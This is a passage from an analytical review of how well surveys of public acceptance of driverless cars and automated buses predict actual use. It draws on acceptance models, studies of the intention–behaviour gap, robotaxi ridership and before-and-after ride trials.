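The hardest error to measure comes from people who have no opinion until a pollster asks for one. Tennant, Stares and Howard explain that people form such opinions by anchoring, which means making sense of an unfamiliar object by attaching it to something they already know. Someone who thinks of driverless cars as another new gadget will draw on feelings about gadgets, while someone who thinks of the morning commute will draw on feelings about other drivers. Pollsters can't easily avoid supplying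 an anchor. Without an explanation, respondents imagine different things, but an explanation may steer their answers. One survey in the review briefed respondents with a Google video that promoted the technology.

*Driverless Futures?* shows how quickly answers can shift. Among the 2,684 people whose first reaction was negative, 38% gave a neutral or positive reply a few questions later, when the researchers asked why the technology should or shouldn't be developed. These people may not have changed their minds, since someone whose first reaction is "scary" may also think the cars could help disabled people. The researchers interpret the shifts as a sign that attitudes are conditional. Either way, a regulator who used the first answer would have counted these people as opponents.

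Survey totals are steadier than individual answers. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* reports that earlier in 2025, 26% of Americans said they would feel safe as passengers and 63% said they wouldn't, within a point of the September results. Changes in individual answers can cancel out across a large sample, so stable totals are good evidence of how the public as a whole responds to a question, but not that each person holds a settled view.

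### Answers with conditions attached

Survey questions about comfort don't let people say they would accept autonomous systems only under certain conditions. Some surveys have offered conditions, and their results come closer to what a regulator would need to know. Ardary (2026) reported in *Poll* that a June 2026 Texas poll found support for the idea of self-driving vehicles, along with demand for stronger safety standards and company accountability. If those Texans had been asked only whether they supported the vehicles, many would have been counted as accepting them, with no record of their conditions.

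In November 2026, YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains, especially with a staff member present. In a March 2026 poll of 2,081 Americans, 53% were unwilling to use robotaxis, and 42% would still refuse if the vehicles were completely safe, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*.

Some of the conditions that survey respondents set would ban robotaxis if regulators enforced them. In the British survey *Driverless Futures?*, 81% of drivers and 79% of non-drivers wanted someone in the vehicle who could take over the driving, though 69% of respondents worried that the people inside might not react fast enough. In the American Heartbeat survey, about three in four respondents wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong.

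Other conditions concern who decides. Three in four Americans in the Heartbeat survey agreed that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation. Those who had ridden in an AV were as likely to agree as those who hadn't, though riders were far more comfortable with the cars. So unfamiliarity alone can't explain why people want communities to have a say. But "a say" could mean a public hearing, a seat on a committee or a veto, and people who agreed may have had different meanings in mind.

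Tennant, Stares and colleagues came closest to asking whether public acceptance should be a condition of deployment. In their British survey, 66% agreed that self-driving vehicles "should only be introduced if they have support from a clear majority". Respondents tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, so the true figure may be lower, but it would have to be much lower to change the overall result. The statement doesn't define support, and the level of support depends on the question. In the same survey, 52% wanted the technology developed, a bare majority, but only 26% would be comfortable using the roads alongside it. The survey also found that 57% had little or no confidence in national governments to regulate its introduction, so many of those who want the rule may not trust the body that would have to apply it.

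### What a good survey can establish

Much of this criticism comes from survey researchers themselves. Tennant, Stares and Howard ask whether it makes sense to survey attitudes before people have experienced the technology. They accept that users adapt quickly, in ways the users themselves can't foresee. But they argue that there are economic and moral reasons to find out what the public thinks beforehand, as the history of biotechnology shows. Most people will also first encounter AVs while driving, walking or cycling near them, so a survey that waited for experienced users would leave out many of the people affected.

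They call for better surveys. Of the 28 academic surveys they reviewed, 25 recruited people online, through crowdsourcing sites, marketing panels or the researchers' own contacts. They gave more weight to the Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, which interviewed about 28,000 people face to face in each of two rounds. It uses a probability sample, in which people are chosen at random and everyone in the population has a known chance of being chosen. Researchers can estimate how far a result is likely to be from the truth more confidently with such a sample than with volunteers, even when the volunteers are weighted to match the census.

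An acceptance survey can establish how common an answer is in a population at a given time and, if the wording and method stay the same, how that changes. Gallup asked in 2018 and 2025 whether people would own or lease a driverless car, and both times 19% said they would. Over the same period, the share who expected such cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%. Because the questions were the same, it is reasonable to conclude that many Americans came to see the cars as inevitable without coming to want one.

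Comparisons between countries need the same care, and some surveys are designed with it. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports on 29 countries where research institutions asked about 42,000 adults the same questions in the same order. On a scale from 0 to 10, 57% rated their comfort with being driven by a driverless car at 3 or lower. Respondents in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most, and those in the Philippines were the least comfortable. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (November 2026) found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy.

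Bautista and colleagues caution that the small differences among countries in the middle of such a list shouldn't count as a ranking. They also found that differences between countries account for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes. The rest is among people in the same country. Even a good national average is therefore a poor guide to what any particular resident thinks, and a city that wants to know whether its residents would allow the cars has to ask them.

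## Does stated acceptance predict what people do?

Even a well-worded survey of a city's own residents would show only what they say, not whether those who say they would ride go on to do so. Most academic studies of AV acceptance don't test this either. They use psychological models in which the intention to use a technology is the last step before use, but they measure intention without measuring use.

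### From beliefs to intention

The simplest of these is the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989. In this model, people who find a technology useful and easy to use form a favourable attitude towards it, which leads them to intend to use it and then to use it. In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues published a broader model, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), in which four beliefs lead to use. An extended version from 2012, UTAUT2, has seven. Nordhoff, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Interrelationships among predictors of automated vehicle acceptance*, tested five of the seven on passengers of automated shuttles in Trikala, Greece.

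| Belief in UTAUT2 | Meaning | What Trikala passengers rated, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | Using it will bring benefits | The shuttle is a useful way to travel |
| Effort expectancy | It is easy to use | Learning to use it is easy for me |
| Social influence | People who matter to me think I should use it | People whose opinions I value want me to use it |
| Facilitating conditions | I have the means and support to use it | I have the knowledge I need to use it |
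| Hedonic motivation | It is enjoyable | Using it is fun |
| Price value | It is worth what it costs | Not asked |
| Habit | I use it without thinking | Not asked |

Facilitating conditions stand out in UTAUT because they also affect use directly. For example, someone may intend to take a driverless bus but find that none stops nearby.

MAVA, the AV-specific model whose stages run from first hearing of the vehicles to using them, includes most of these beliefs and adds many more. It separates people's judgements of the vehicle and the service, including safety and fares, from their own characteristics, such as age, personality and travel habits. These characteristics can change an intention directly or change how much each belief affects it. Fonzone, Fountas and colleagues, in *How Autonomous Bus Trials Affect Passengers' Views*, value the model's basis in research but note that it has up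 to 70 factors and may be too unwieldy to apply.

### What it means to explain 83% of intention

Researchers can't observe an intention or a sense of usefulness directly, so they infer them from answers to several related questions. They usually do this with structural equation modelling, as in the Trikala study. Six shuttles ran along a 2.5 km route through the city centre at about 13 km/h, each with a steward on board. Between December 2015 and February 2016, 315 people who had ridden at least once filled in a questionnaire.

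The researchers began with a measurement model, which estimates how strongly each answer reflects the hidden quantity behind it. Three statements stood for intention: that passengers would use the shuttles if they had access to them, that they planned to use a permanent service, and that they meant to ride again during the trial. The answers had loadings between 0.80 and 0.90, where 1 would mean that an answer reflected intention and nothing else. The researchers then estimated a structural model, which relates the hidden quantities to each other. Leaving out the terms for travel habits and experience, its equation for intention is:

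*intention = b₁ × usefulness + b₂ × ease + b₃ × social influence + b₄ × facilitating conditions + b₅ × enjoyment + error*

Each *b* is the expected difference in intention, in standard deviations, between two people who are one standard deviation apart on that belief and alike on the others. Enjoyment had the largest *b*, at 0.48, followed by usefulness at 0.37. In the model, one belief can also affect another. Passengers who found the shuttle easier to use also found it more useful (0.66), so ease raised intention through usefulness by about 0.24 (0.66 × 0.37).

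The headline result of such a study is usually the share of variance explained, or R²:

*R² = 1 − (variance of the error ÷ variance of intention)*

In Trikala, R² was 0.72, so the model accounted for 72% of the variation in how strongly passengers intended to ride. A higher R² doesn't make a model more believable. A second version of the model explained 86% but fitted the data badly. It scored 0.66 on a common index of fit, and the first version scored 0.96. Researchers usually want at least 0.90.

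Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, found a similar figure in a much larger sample of 18,603 licensed drivers in 17 countries. The same five beliefs explained 82.7% of the variance in intention to use Level 3 cars, in which a driver must stay ready to take over. Usefulness was the strongest predictor (0.38), followed by social influence (0.33) and enjoyment (0.19).

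The 82.7% figure measures how well people's answers to some questions predict their answers to others in the same questionnaire, not how accurately they predict behaviour. The respondents had read a description of a Level 3 car, and nobody recorded whether they later bought or drove one. Saravanos says that the outcome is a reported intention, which may not fully predict behaviour.

The beliefs in that study were also hard to tell apart from the intention they were supposed to explain. After allowing for measurement error, the estimated correlation with intention was 0.97 for usefulness and 0.95 for social influence. Saravanos suggests that these answers may all partly reflect a general liking for the cars. If so, much of the 82.7% comes from using one measure of that liking to predict another. The model also did slightly worse than a simple linear benchmark at predicting answers that the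 analyst had held back.

Even a perfect correlation between intention and use would not show how much people will ride, because a correlation does not depend on the overall level of either. Suppose three neighbours say they would take ten, five and one robotaxi rides a month, but each takes only a fifth as many. The correlation between their answers and their rides is 1, but a company that planned its fleet on those answers would have five times as many cars as it needed.

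Both studies also left out price value and habit. Saravanos had no comparable questions about price, and habit means little for a car that hardly anyone has driven. These are sensible reasons, but price and habit probably do more than anything else on the list to determine how often people take a ride.

### The gap between intending and acting

Psychologists have studied how well intentions predict behaviour for about 50 years, mostly outside transport. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report the best-known estimate, which Paschal Sheeran made in 2002 by pooling ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies. The average correlation between an intention and later behaviour was 0.53. Squaring that figure shows that intentions accounted for 28% of the variance in behaviour, as McDermott (2016) points out.

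A recent update, Conner and Norman's *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (2025), combined six meta-analyses covering 465 studies and found a lower average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and behavior. At that level, intentions explain 18% of the variance in behavior. If 100 people had strong intentions, 100 had weak ones, and half of the 200 acted, about 71 of those with strong intentions would act, compared with about 29 of those with weak ones.

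This allows a rough estimate of how much of the variance in actual use the 17-country model would explain. If intention to use a Level 3 car predicted use as well as intentions predict behaviour on average, and if beliefs affected use only through intention, the five beliefs would explain about 15% of the variance in use (0.827 × 0.42²), compared with 83% of the variance in intention.

Even 0.42 may be too high for a new service, because many intentions in these studies are intentions to keep doing something. Someone who runs every week and intends to run next week will probably do so, but habit may explain this as well as intention does. In the 239 studies that took past behaviour into account, the correlation fell to 0.22. For almost everyone, riding in a driverless car would be a new behaviour, so 0.22 may be the better guide. Conner and Norman caution that this kind of adjustment can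 understate the effect of attitudes, because researchers usually measure past and later behaviour in the same way.

Correlations also can't show that intentions cause behaviour, which matters to anyone planning a campaign to make the public keener on AVs. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviewed 47 experiments that raised the intentions of a randomly chosen group and compared its behaviour with a control group's. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average and behaviour by 0.36. The average person in the treated group had stronger intentions than about 75% of the control group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64% of it. So campaigns can work, but an official who judged one by the change in intentions would overestimate its effect on behaviour.

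Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010), in *Does the Technology Acceptance Model predict Actual Use?*, reviewed the evidence on technology specifically. They found that intention to use a technology was likely to correlate with actual use, while perceived usefulness and ease of use were less likely to. If a researcher has to choose, intention is therefore the best of the three to ask about.

Sheeran traced the gap between intention and behaviour mainly to people who intend to act and then don't, whom he called "inclined abstainers". Some forget, some miss the opportunity and some change their minds at the last moment. Sheeran and Webb conclude that an intention's stability over time is the best predictor of whether people will carry it out, and that experience helps to make intentions stable, at least until habit takes over. Most respondents in AV surveys have no experience of AVs, and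 many of the Britons in *Driverless Futures?* changed their answers within a single questionnaire.

### Two bus services

For *Word of mouth and behavioural intentions of the automated bus service*, Guo, Susilo and colleagues (2022) ran a panel survey in Stockholm, where automated buses shared public roads with other traffic. People's travel needs strongly influenced whether they intended to use the buses and recommend them to others, but their intention had no significant effect on whether they used the service.

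A result that is not statistically significant makes a strong effect unlikely, but the study may have missed a weak one. If intention had predicted bus use as well as it predicts behaviour on average, a simple comparison of about 40 people would have had a good chance of detecting the link. Guo and colleagues later studied 363 users of a Swedish shuttle and, according to a summary by Fonzone and colleagues, also found that intentions alone did not strongly predict use.

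The most likely explanation is that a bus on a short fixed route suits only some journeys. A resident who is enthusiastic about automation may never need to go where the bus goes, while a commuter with no opinion about it may board every morning because it is the first bus to arrive. That would fit UTAUT, in which circumstances affect use directly, but it limits what researchers can learn by asking people how they feel.

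CAVForth, a more ambitious service in eastern Scotland, carried passengers between towns on a full-sized automated bus. Its 22 km route used ordinary roads and motorways, and the bus travelled at up to 80 km/h. Fonzone and colleagues surveyed 490 passengers, of whom 61.7% said the technology had exceeded their expectations and 71.1% said they were highly likely to recommend the service. In February 2025 the operator withdrew the service because too few people were using it.

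This result does not clearly count against acceptance research, because an ordinary bus might also have failed on the route. Travel there had declined since the Covid pandemic, and the project's funding was ending. Nothing in the passengers' answers suggests that automation put anyone off, but testing this would require comparing passenger numbers with those on similar conventional routes over the same period.

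The survey's result is compatible with the bus's failure because the researchers questioned only people who had chosen to board, and the service closed because too many others did not. Even if all 490 respondents had promised to recommend the bus, it could still have run nearly empty. Passengers also rate a service on more than its driving, and Fonzone and colleagues say that the choice of how to travel depends on much else, including what other transport is available. The 71.1% figure measured satisfaction and was not a forecast of demand.

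### Ten journeys on paper in Wuhan

Robotaxis in Wuhan seem to offer a better test, because Baidu's Apollo Go has carried large numbers of passengers there. In *From Trial to Deployment*, Cai and Wang (2026) aimed to study how travellers adopt a service that is already running, which most earlier research could not do. They analysed 336 responses, some collected at more than 40 of the service's pick-up and drop-off points in October 2024 and the rest online in March 2025. About 60% of respondents had ridden in one of the cars.

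The study's "adoption behavior", however, is a set of choices on a questionnaire. Respondents read about ten journeys across the city and ranked four ways of making each: robotaxi, taxi or ride-hailing, public transport and private car. A person's adoption score is the number of times they ranked the robotaxi first, from 0 to 10. About half of respondents did so at least five times. These are stated preferences, so someone who never rode in a robotaxi could still score 10.

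Cai and Wang made the scenarios realistic in other ways, taking prices and journey times from the companies' own apps and a mapping service at rush hour. One trip of about 4.7 km would take 19 minutes by robotaxi for 10.42 yuan, or 18 minutes by taxi for 12 yuan, making the robotaxi 13% cheaper. Yet they also report that subsidies had cut Apollo Go's fares to roughly a third of what ordinary taxis charged. Riding at a third of the usual price is weaker evidence of enthusiasm for driverless cars than riding at full price, and a forecast based on either fare might fail once the fare changed.

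The respondents seem to have known that their use would depend on price. About 59% planned to use the robotaxis regularly, but only 36% said they would continue to ride often if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of ordinary taxis, and 34% said they would not. Even if everyone acted as they said, a company that counted the 59% as future customers would lose many of them by ending the subsidy.

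In the structural equation model, the strongest predictor of the adoption score was a factor that Cai and Wang named "Cost Sensitivity", with a coefficient of 0.79. People with high scores on this factor were the least sensitive to price, because the answer that contributes most to it is agreement with continuing to ride at taxi-level fares. Cai and Wang take the result to show that people choose robotaxis for the economic benefit. A better reading is that people who would pay more for a robotaxi also chose it more often in the survey, which is unsurprising and is weak evidence of how many rides they would buy.

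The sample also has limits. More than 80% of respondents were between 20 and 39, and 63% had a university degree. The response rate was about 20% among ride-hailing drivers, who saw the robotaxis as competition, and 50% among everyone else.

### Seven per cent of a large country

Unlike CAVForth, American robotaxis are attracting more riders even though most of the public says it would be uncomfortable using them. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, reports that Waymo provided fewer than 1 million trips in 2023, 4 million in 2024, and more than 250,000 a week by June 2025. Between AAA's 2023 and 2024 surveys, the share of drivers afraid to ride changed by two percentage points.

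Waymo's ridership is mostly consistent with the low comfort Pew's survey found. The 7% of US adults who were extremely or very comfortable are about 18 million people. Waymo was selling 250,000 rides a week, or about 13 million a year. If each of those 18 million people had taken one ride every 17 months, they would have accounted for all of Waymo's rides.

Most of them live far from a robotaxi, so a local calculation is more realistic. Suppose 5 million adults lived within reach of the service and 7% of them, or 350,000, were comfortable with it. If the other 93% never rode, those 350,000 would each have to ride about three times a month to produce 250,000 rides a week, which is plausible for people who already use taxis.

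The percentage is a poor forecast of demand because the survey didn't ask how often anyone would ride. If those 350,000 people each rode once a year, Waymo would sell about 6,700 rides a week. If they all commuted by robotaxi, there and back five days a week, it would sell 3.5 million. Even if a planner knew the comfort figure exactly, the high estimate would be more than 500 times the low one.

The 7% of adults who were very comfortable and the 5% who had already ridden were largely different people. Only four in ten riders were very comfortable, so roughly 2% of adults were in both groups, while 3% had ridden but were less than very comfortable. Using the comfort question to predict who would ride would therefore have missed a majority of riders. Psychologists who study the intention gap worry mostly about the opposite case, people who mean to act and don't.

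Ridership is also a flawed measure of acceptance. It depends on how many cars the company has and where it sends them. Waymo planned to more than double its fleet in 2026, according to Contrary Research, which would produce more rides even if nobody's opinion changed. Some trips are taken by visitors or curious people who ride only once. A paid ride shows only that one person preferred the car to the alternatives at that price and moment, not that the rider's neighbours agree to share the road with it.

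Still, if acceptance means actual use, these cases are evidence against using surveys to decide deployment. A rule based on how comfortable people said they were would have blocked a service that was selling millions of rides a year. A rule that required most passengers to recommend the service would have approved a bus that too few people rode.

### Liking Waymo less and considering it more

People's feelings about a company and their willingness to consider using it can also move in opposite directions within the same survey. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (October 2026) uses a daily survey of how Americans see brands. Waymo's impression score, which reflects whether people feel good or bad about the brand, had fallen over the year. Its consideration score, which reflects whether they would think of using it, had risen at an increasing pace.

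One explanation is that Waymo became available to more people. It opened in several new cities during the year, and a resident of Denver had little reason to consider a service that didn't run there. Advertising may also have helped. MediaPost's *Ride Share Companies Waymo, Lyft Lean Into Safety, Cost Savings* (2026) reported in June that Waymo was launching its first national brand campaign, timed to the football World Cup. But a campaign might be expected to improve people's impression of the company too, so advertising can't be the full explanation.

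The two scores may also reflect different people. As a brand becomes better known, some people who had no view of it form a bad one, while others who live nearby start to think of it as a way home from the airport. The scores could then move apart even if nobody who dislikes the cars plans to ride in them. But people like the nurse in San Diego, who dislikes the idea and rides anyway, would produce the same pattern.

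The divergence is awkward for a regulator because either score could be taken as a measure of public acceptance. Consideration is closer to use, but it is still self-reported, and the score doesn't measure how many people went on to book a ride.

### Who, what and how much

Surveys are most useful for comparing people. The average correlation between intention and behaviour, 0.42, is far from perfect but high enough to identify a group that is more likely than others to ride first. The Trikala passengers who drove more often had weaker intentions to use the shuttle, so a transit agency would do better to look for its first customers among people who drive less.

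Demographic profiles help less than one might expect. In the 17-country study, age, gender and experience with driver-assistance systems each had a coefficient of 0.03 or less once the analysis controlled for people's beliefs. A company looking for early adopters should probably ask people whether the cars would be useful to them, rather than assume that young men will come first. Where the service is limited to a few cities, the company's choice of cities also limits who can adopt early.

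Surveys can also help show which features of a service matter, though the results apply only to the kind of vehicle studied. Enjoyment mattered most to people riding a slow shuttle that was new to their city, while usefulness mattered most to drivers imagining owning a self-driving car. In Scotland, passengers who were satisfied with the smoothness and noise of the ride were more likely to say that the bus had exceeded their expectations. J.D. Power found in 2026 that 54% of consumers had high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food and 31% for transporting children, which is a good reason to introduce them for food pickup first.

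Evidence about behaviour gives some support for asking about enjoyment. Conner and Norman report that people's feelings about an activity, such as whether it is pleasant, correlate with their later behaviour at about 0.30, compared with 0.19 for their judgement of its benefits. None of this proves that a more enjoyable ride would attract more riders. The Trikala and 17-country studies questioned people only once, and people who already like the idea of driverless vehicles may rate everything about them more highly.

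Surveys have not shown how much people will use robotaxis. The intention models leave out fares and habit, a correlation does not show total use, and the number of rides depends heavily on how many cars a company supplies. Researchers could use stated choices to forecast use if they checked them against behaviour. Cai and Wang, for example, could ask respondents for permission to compare their ten choices with the trips on their Apollo Go accounts over the following year. If people who chose the robotaxi for half of the journeys in the survey took it for a twentieth of their real ones, planners in another city would know roughly how far to scale down such answers, at least at Wuhan's fares.

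## Does riding in the vehicles, or living among them, change opinion?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. In the Heartbeat survey of early 2026, Batur and Pendyala found that nearly 72% of riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. Pew found a similar gap using a stricter measure. Bishop reports that four in ten riders would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of people who had never ridden.

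News reports often present such gaps as evidence that riding improves people's opinions. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Taxis Gain Trust Among Users* (2024) reported that consumers are sceptical until they try the cars and then become more positive. In the J.D. Power study behind that report, confidence was 76% among people who had tried a robotaxi and 20% among people who hadn't. If riding explains the difference, many people will soon change the opinions they gave in surveys before the cars arrived, and a city could raise acceptance by giving away rides. If riders already liked the idea before they got in, free rides would achieve much less.

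### How the gap could arise with no change of mind

The difference between riders and non-riders may be a selection effect, caused by who chose to ride and not by anything that happened in the car. The Heartbeat figures are enough to calculate how strong that effect would have to be to explain the difference.

The 51-point gap in comfort between people who have ridden and people who haven't could appear even if riding never changed anyone's mind. Among 1,000 adults who answer as the survey's respondents did, 70 have ridden, and about 50 of them are comfortable. Of the 930 who haven't ridden, about 197 are comfortable. If riding had no effect, 247 people were comfortable all along, and 50 of them (20%) took a ride, compared with 20 (3%) of the 753 who were uncomfortable. The whole gap would then appear because comfortable people were seven or eight times as likely to ride.

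The opposite assumption fits the data equally well. If comfort had nothing to do with who rode, about 15 of the 70 riders would have been comfortable beforehand, and another 35 would have become comfortable because of the ride.

| Effect of riding | Riders comfortable before | Riders comfortable now | Share of comfortable people who rode | Share of uncomfortable people who rode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
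| None | 50 of 70 | 50 of 70 | 20% | 3% |
| Moderate | 39 of 70 | 50 of 70 | 17% | 4% |
| Explains the whole gap | 15 of 70 | 50 of 70 | 7% | 7% |

A single survey would give the same results in all three cases. Batur and Pendyala correctly call experience "the strongest predictor of comfort", but their data can't support their further claim that it shapes attitudes.

A sevenfold difference in who rides is quite plausible. In the same survey, adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 or over (12.8% against 1.1%). People with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education (18.1% against 3.1%). Riding can't have caused these differences in age and education, and younger and more educated people were also more comfortable with the cars.

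To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know what riders thought before they rode. Pew could find out fairly cheaply because it surveys a standing panel. It could ask the same people its February 2026 question again a year later, then look up the earlier answers of those who had taken their first ride in between. If most of them had already been comfortable, selection would explain most of the gap. Pew would also need to check how much opinion had changed among people who still hadn't ridden, since news about the cars reaches both groups.

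### Five ways to study exposure

Trial-exposure studies measure people's opinions after, or both before and after, they ride in the vehicles or live near them. Most of the available designs can produce a favourable result even if exposure has no effect.

| Design | What researchers do | What else could explain a favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey after a ride | Question passengers once | Passengers liked the idea already |
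| Before and after | Question the same volunteers twice | Volunteers want to please their hosts |
| Panel | Question the same people over months or years | People who lose interest drop out |
| Repeated city polls | Question a new sample of residents each time | Other events changed opinion in between |
| Randomised exposure | Choose by lot who rides | Chance, if the groups are small |

Zoellick and colleagues surveyed shuttle passengers in Berlin after they had ridden, and passengers on the CAVForth bus were also surveyed after riding. Surveys of this kind tend to find very high approval. *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites a pilot in Arlington, Texas, in which 99% of riders felt safe and 97% supported the technology more broadly. In a Minnesota pilot, 96.4% of respondents had a positive attitude towards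 the technology's safety after riding. Yet 43% of American adults told Pew that they would be "not at all comfortable" in a driverless car, and such people seldom board one for a demonstration.

### What changes after a test ride

Asking people before the ride as well as after removes part of the problem. Shi and colleagues surveyed 166 people before and after they rode about 200 metres in a university's test car at a 2019 conference on automated vehicles in Florida. The number who agreed or strongly agreed that the technology was safe rose from 72 (43%) to 131 (79%). Most of the change came from people who had been neutral, with neutral answers falling from 81 to 28.

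Other before-and-after studies also report improvement. Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke (2021), in *Does a Test Ride Influence Attitude towards Autonomous Vehicles?*, took 27 people onto a public road in a Level 2 car, which needs a human driver and so is not autonomous. Their attitudes towards autonomous vehicles still improved significantly. Paddeu, Parkhurst and Shergold, in *Passenger Comfort and Trust on First-time Use of a Shared Autonomous Shuttle*, gave 55 people rides around a disused English airfield. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust rose from 6.79 to 7.84 and comfort from 6.63 to 7.48. People who drove a car every day had less trust than the others before the ride and more afterwards.

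These are real changes in what people answered, and a selection effect can't produce them, because the researchers compared each group with itself. Selection can still limit whom the findings apply to. In Paddeu and colleagues' study, 77 people applied for a place, so everyone who took part had wanted to. Participants also know roughly what the researchers hope to hear, and someone who has just spent an hour as their guest may well mark an eight where she would have told a stranger on the phone seven.

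*Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America* (Mason, Carney and Gaspar, 2022) describes how researchers in Iowa recruited riders. They emailed 701 older adults on a research register and also advertised locally. An online survey was completed by 235 people, of whom 189 qualified and 85 rode. The researchers excluded people who were prone to motion sickness, were uncomfortable riding with strangers, or had an anxiety disorder and a recent panic attack. More than 83% of the riders had at least an undergraduate degree. The researchers acknowledge that they probably missed people who were reluctant to ride.

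Their 90-minute route included highways, small towns and a gravel road. After it, participants trusted automated vehicles more, thought them more reliable and were less suspicious of them. Their intention to use one also rose, with a p-value of 0.023, which means that a difference this large would turn up about 2% of the time if the ride had no effect. But the researchers had analysed 14 questions. If a ride changed nothing and the answers were independent of each other, the chance that at least one question would still pass the usual 5% test is:

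*1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51*

Mason and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which adjusts each p-value for the number of tests. The gains in trust and reliability remained statistically significant after the adjustment, but the p-value for intention rose to 0.121, so that gain could easily be due to chance. A larger study might have confirmed it. In this study, the ride improved how people felt about the vehicles but did not clearly make them more likely to plan on using one.

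The gain in trust may also partly reflect a pleasant outing with friendly staff. The software drove 58% of the route in the project's first phase and 93% in the third, with a safety driver doing the rest, but riders' opinions improved by similar amounts in every phase. With 85 people spread over three phases, the study could have missed a modest difference between them.

### When the ride goes badly

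For *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 161 people before and after a trip on a slow shuttle in Dunedin, Florida. A research assistant on board counted the abrupt stops, recording differences between rides that researchers often overlook. The shuttle braked hard for overtaking cars, pedestrians and overhanging branches, and when its communications dropped out. Passengers didn't choose how many abrupt stops they experienced, so comparing smooth rides with rough ones gives better evidence of whether the ride itself changes opinion than comparing riders with non-riders.

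Passengers who experienced more abrupt stops were more likely to have a lower opinion of the shuttle afterward. In the researchers' model, each extra stop multiplied by about seven the odds that a passenger's comfort would fall rather than stay the same. One stop ended in a rear-end collision. Nobody was hurt, but all four participants on board became less comfortable with riding in the shuttle and with driving near it.

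Long and colleagues also asked their passengers how comfortable they would be as pedestrians and as drivers near the shuttle. They conclude that the stops reduced people's comfort most as drivers, and they repeat this in the journal version, *Before and after riding* (2025). The coefficients in the 2023 version suggest the reverse, since each extra stop only about doubled the odds of a worse opinion when people answered as drivers. All these answers came from passengers imagining themselves on the road outside. The Dunedin passengers were also unusually willing to begin with, and only one of them chose "very uncomfortable" before the ride.

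### Has anyone randomised the ride?

No published study appears to have randomly assigned some people to ride in an automated vehicle and others not to, and then compared the two groups' opinions. The closest is a Florida experiment in which 104 older drivers tried both an automated shuttle and a driving simulator in automated mode. According to University of Florida's *How Do Older Drivers Perceive Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Technology?* (2021), the researchers randomly assigned 54 to try the shuttle first and 50 to try the simulator first, and surveyed everyone at the start and after each experience. Ratings of safety, trust and usefulness rose, and the two groups did not differ overall.

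The experiment can compare a real ride with a simulated one, but not with no ride, because everyone eventually rode the shuttle. The simulator seems to have raised opinions about as much as the shuttle did. Either a simulation is as persuasive as a real ride, or some of the rise came from taking part in a study and answering the same questions again. The abstract of *Older drivers’ experience with automated vehicle technology* (2021) also reports that some ratings changed over time in ways that depended on the order of the two rides, which complicates the comparison.

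Other researchers have randomised information instead of rides. Bai (2024), in *When Innovation Meets Resistance*, registered a plan to assign 1,200 people to four groups, including one that would read about the economic benefits of autonomous taxis and one that would read neutral science. This design can test whether arguments change opinions, but not whether riding in the vehicles does.

A randomised trial of riding would be practical. Suppose a university picked 2,000 Denver residents at random and sent half of them a voucher for a free robotaxi ride. Not everyone would use it, and some people without one would ride anyway. Say 37% of the voucher group and 7% of the others rode, and that afterwards 31% of the voucher group and 25% of the others were comfortable. The researchers would compare everyone in each group, whether they rode or not, and then scale up the difference:

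*effect of riding = (31 − 25) ÷ (0.37 − 0.07) = 20 percentage points*

This is the effect on people who rode because of the voucher, assuming the voucher itself changed no one's mind. Those are the people a city would reach by giving away rides. Waymo could have learned something similar when it gradually admitted people from its sign-up lists. If it had chosen the order at random, a survey halfway through could have compared people who had access with people still waiting. But everyone on the lists wanted to ride, so the result would not apply to sceptics.

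### After the novelty

A questionnaire that people fill in minutes after their first trip can't show whether the effect lasts. For *The dynamic and long-term changes of automated bus service adoption*, Zhao, Susilo and Pernestål (2022) surveyed people in Stockholm six, 11 and 14 months after an automated bus service started. At first, people were drawn to the bus if they felt they had enough information about it. Later, a less comfortable ride than they had expected, a longer journey or too few buses discouraged them from continuing to use it. Zhao and colleagues advise operators to run the buses more often and make them more comfortable, changes that would improve any bus route.

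An automated minibus with an attendant ran on public roads in Berlin's Alt-Tegel district in 2021 and 2022. A researcher who surveyed residents says in polisMOBILITY's *Autonomous and connected driving in public transport* that there was no fundamental problem of acceptance, but few people used the minibus in everyday life, as happened with CAVForth.

Following people over time is difficult, and those who stay in a study may not be typical. Öztürker, de Almeida Correia and van Arem (2024), in *Ride experience in automated minibuses*, studied a trial in the Dutch town of Helmond that ran for only two months. Of the 112 participants, 45 answered the surveys both before and after riding. Nearly half of the final sample had a professional interest in automated driving, and 40% had already ridden in an automated minibus elsewhere. The ride changed how they weighed travel time, cost and waiting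 when choosing between the minibus and other transport. But their average score for the statement that a self-driving bus saves time barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.73, perhaps because the minibus had a top speed of 16 km/h.

### Living among the vehicles

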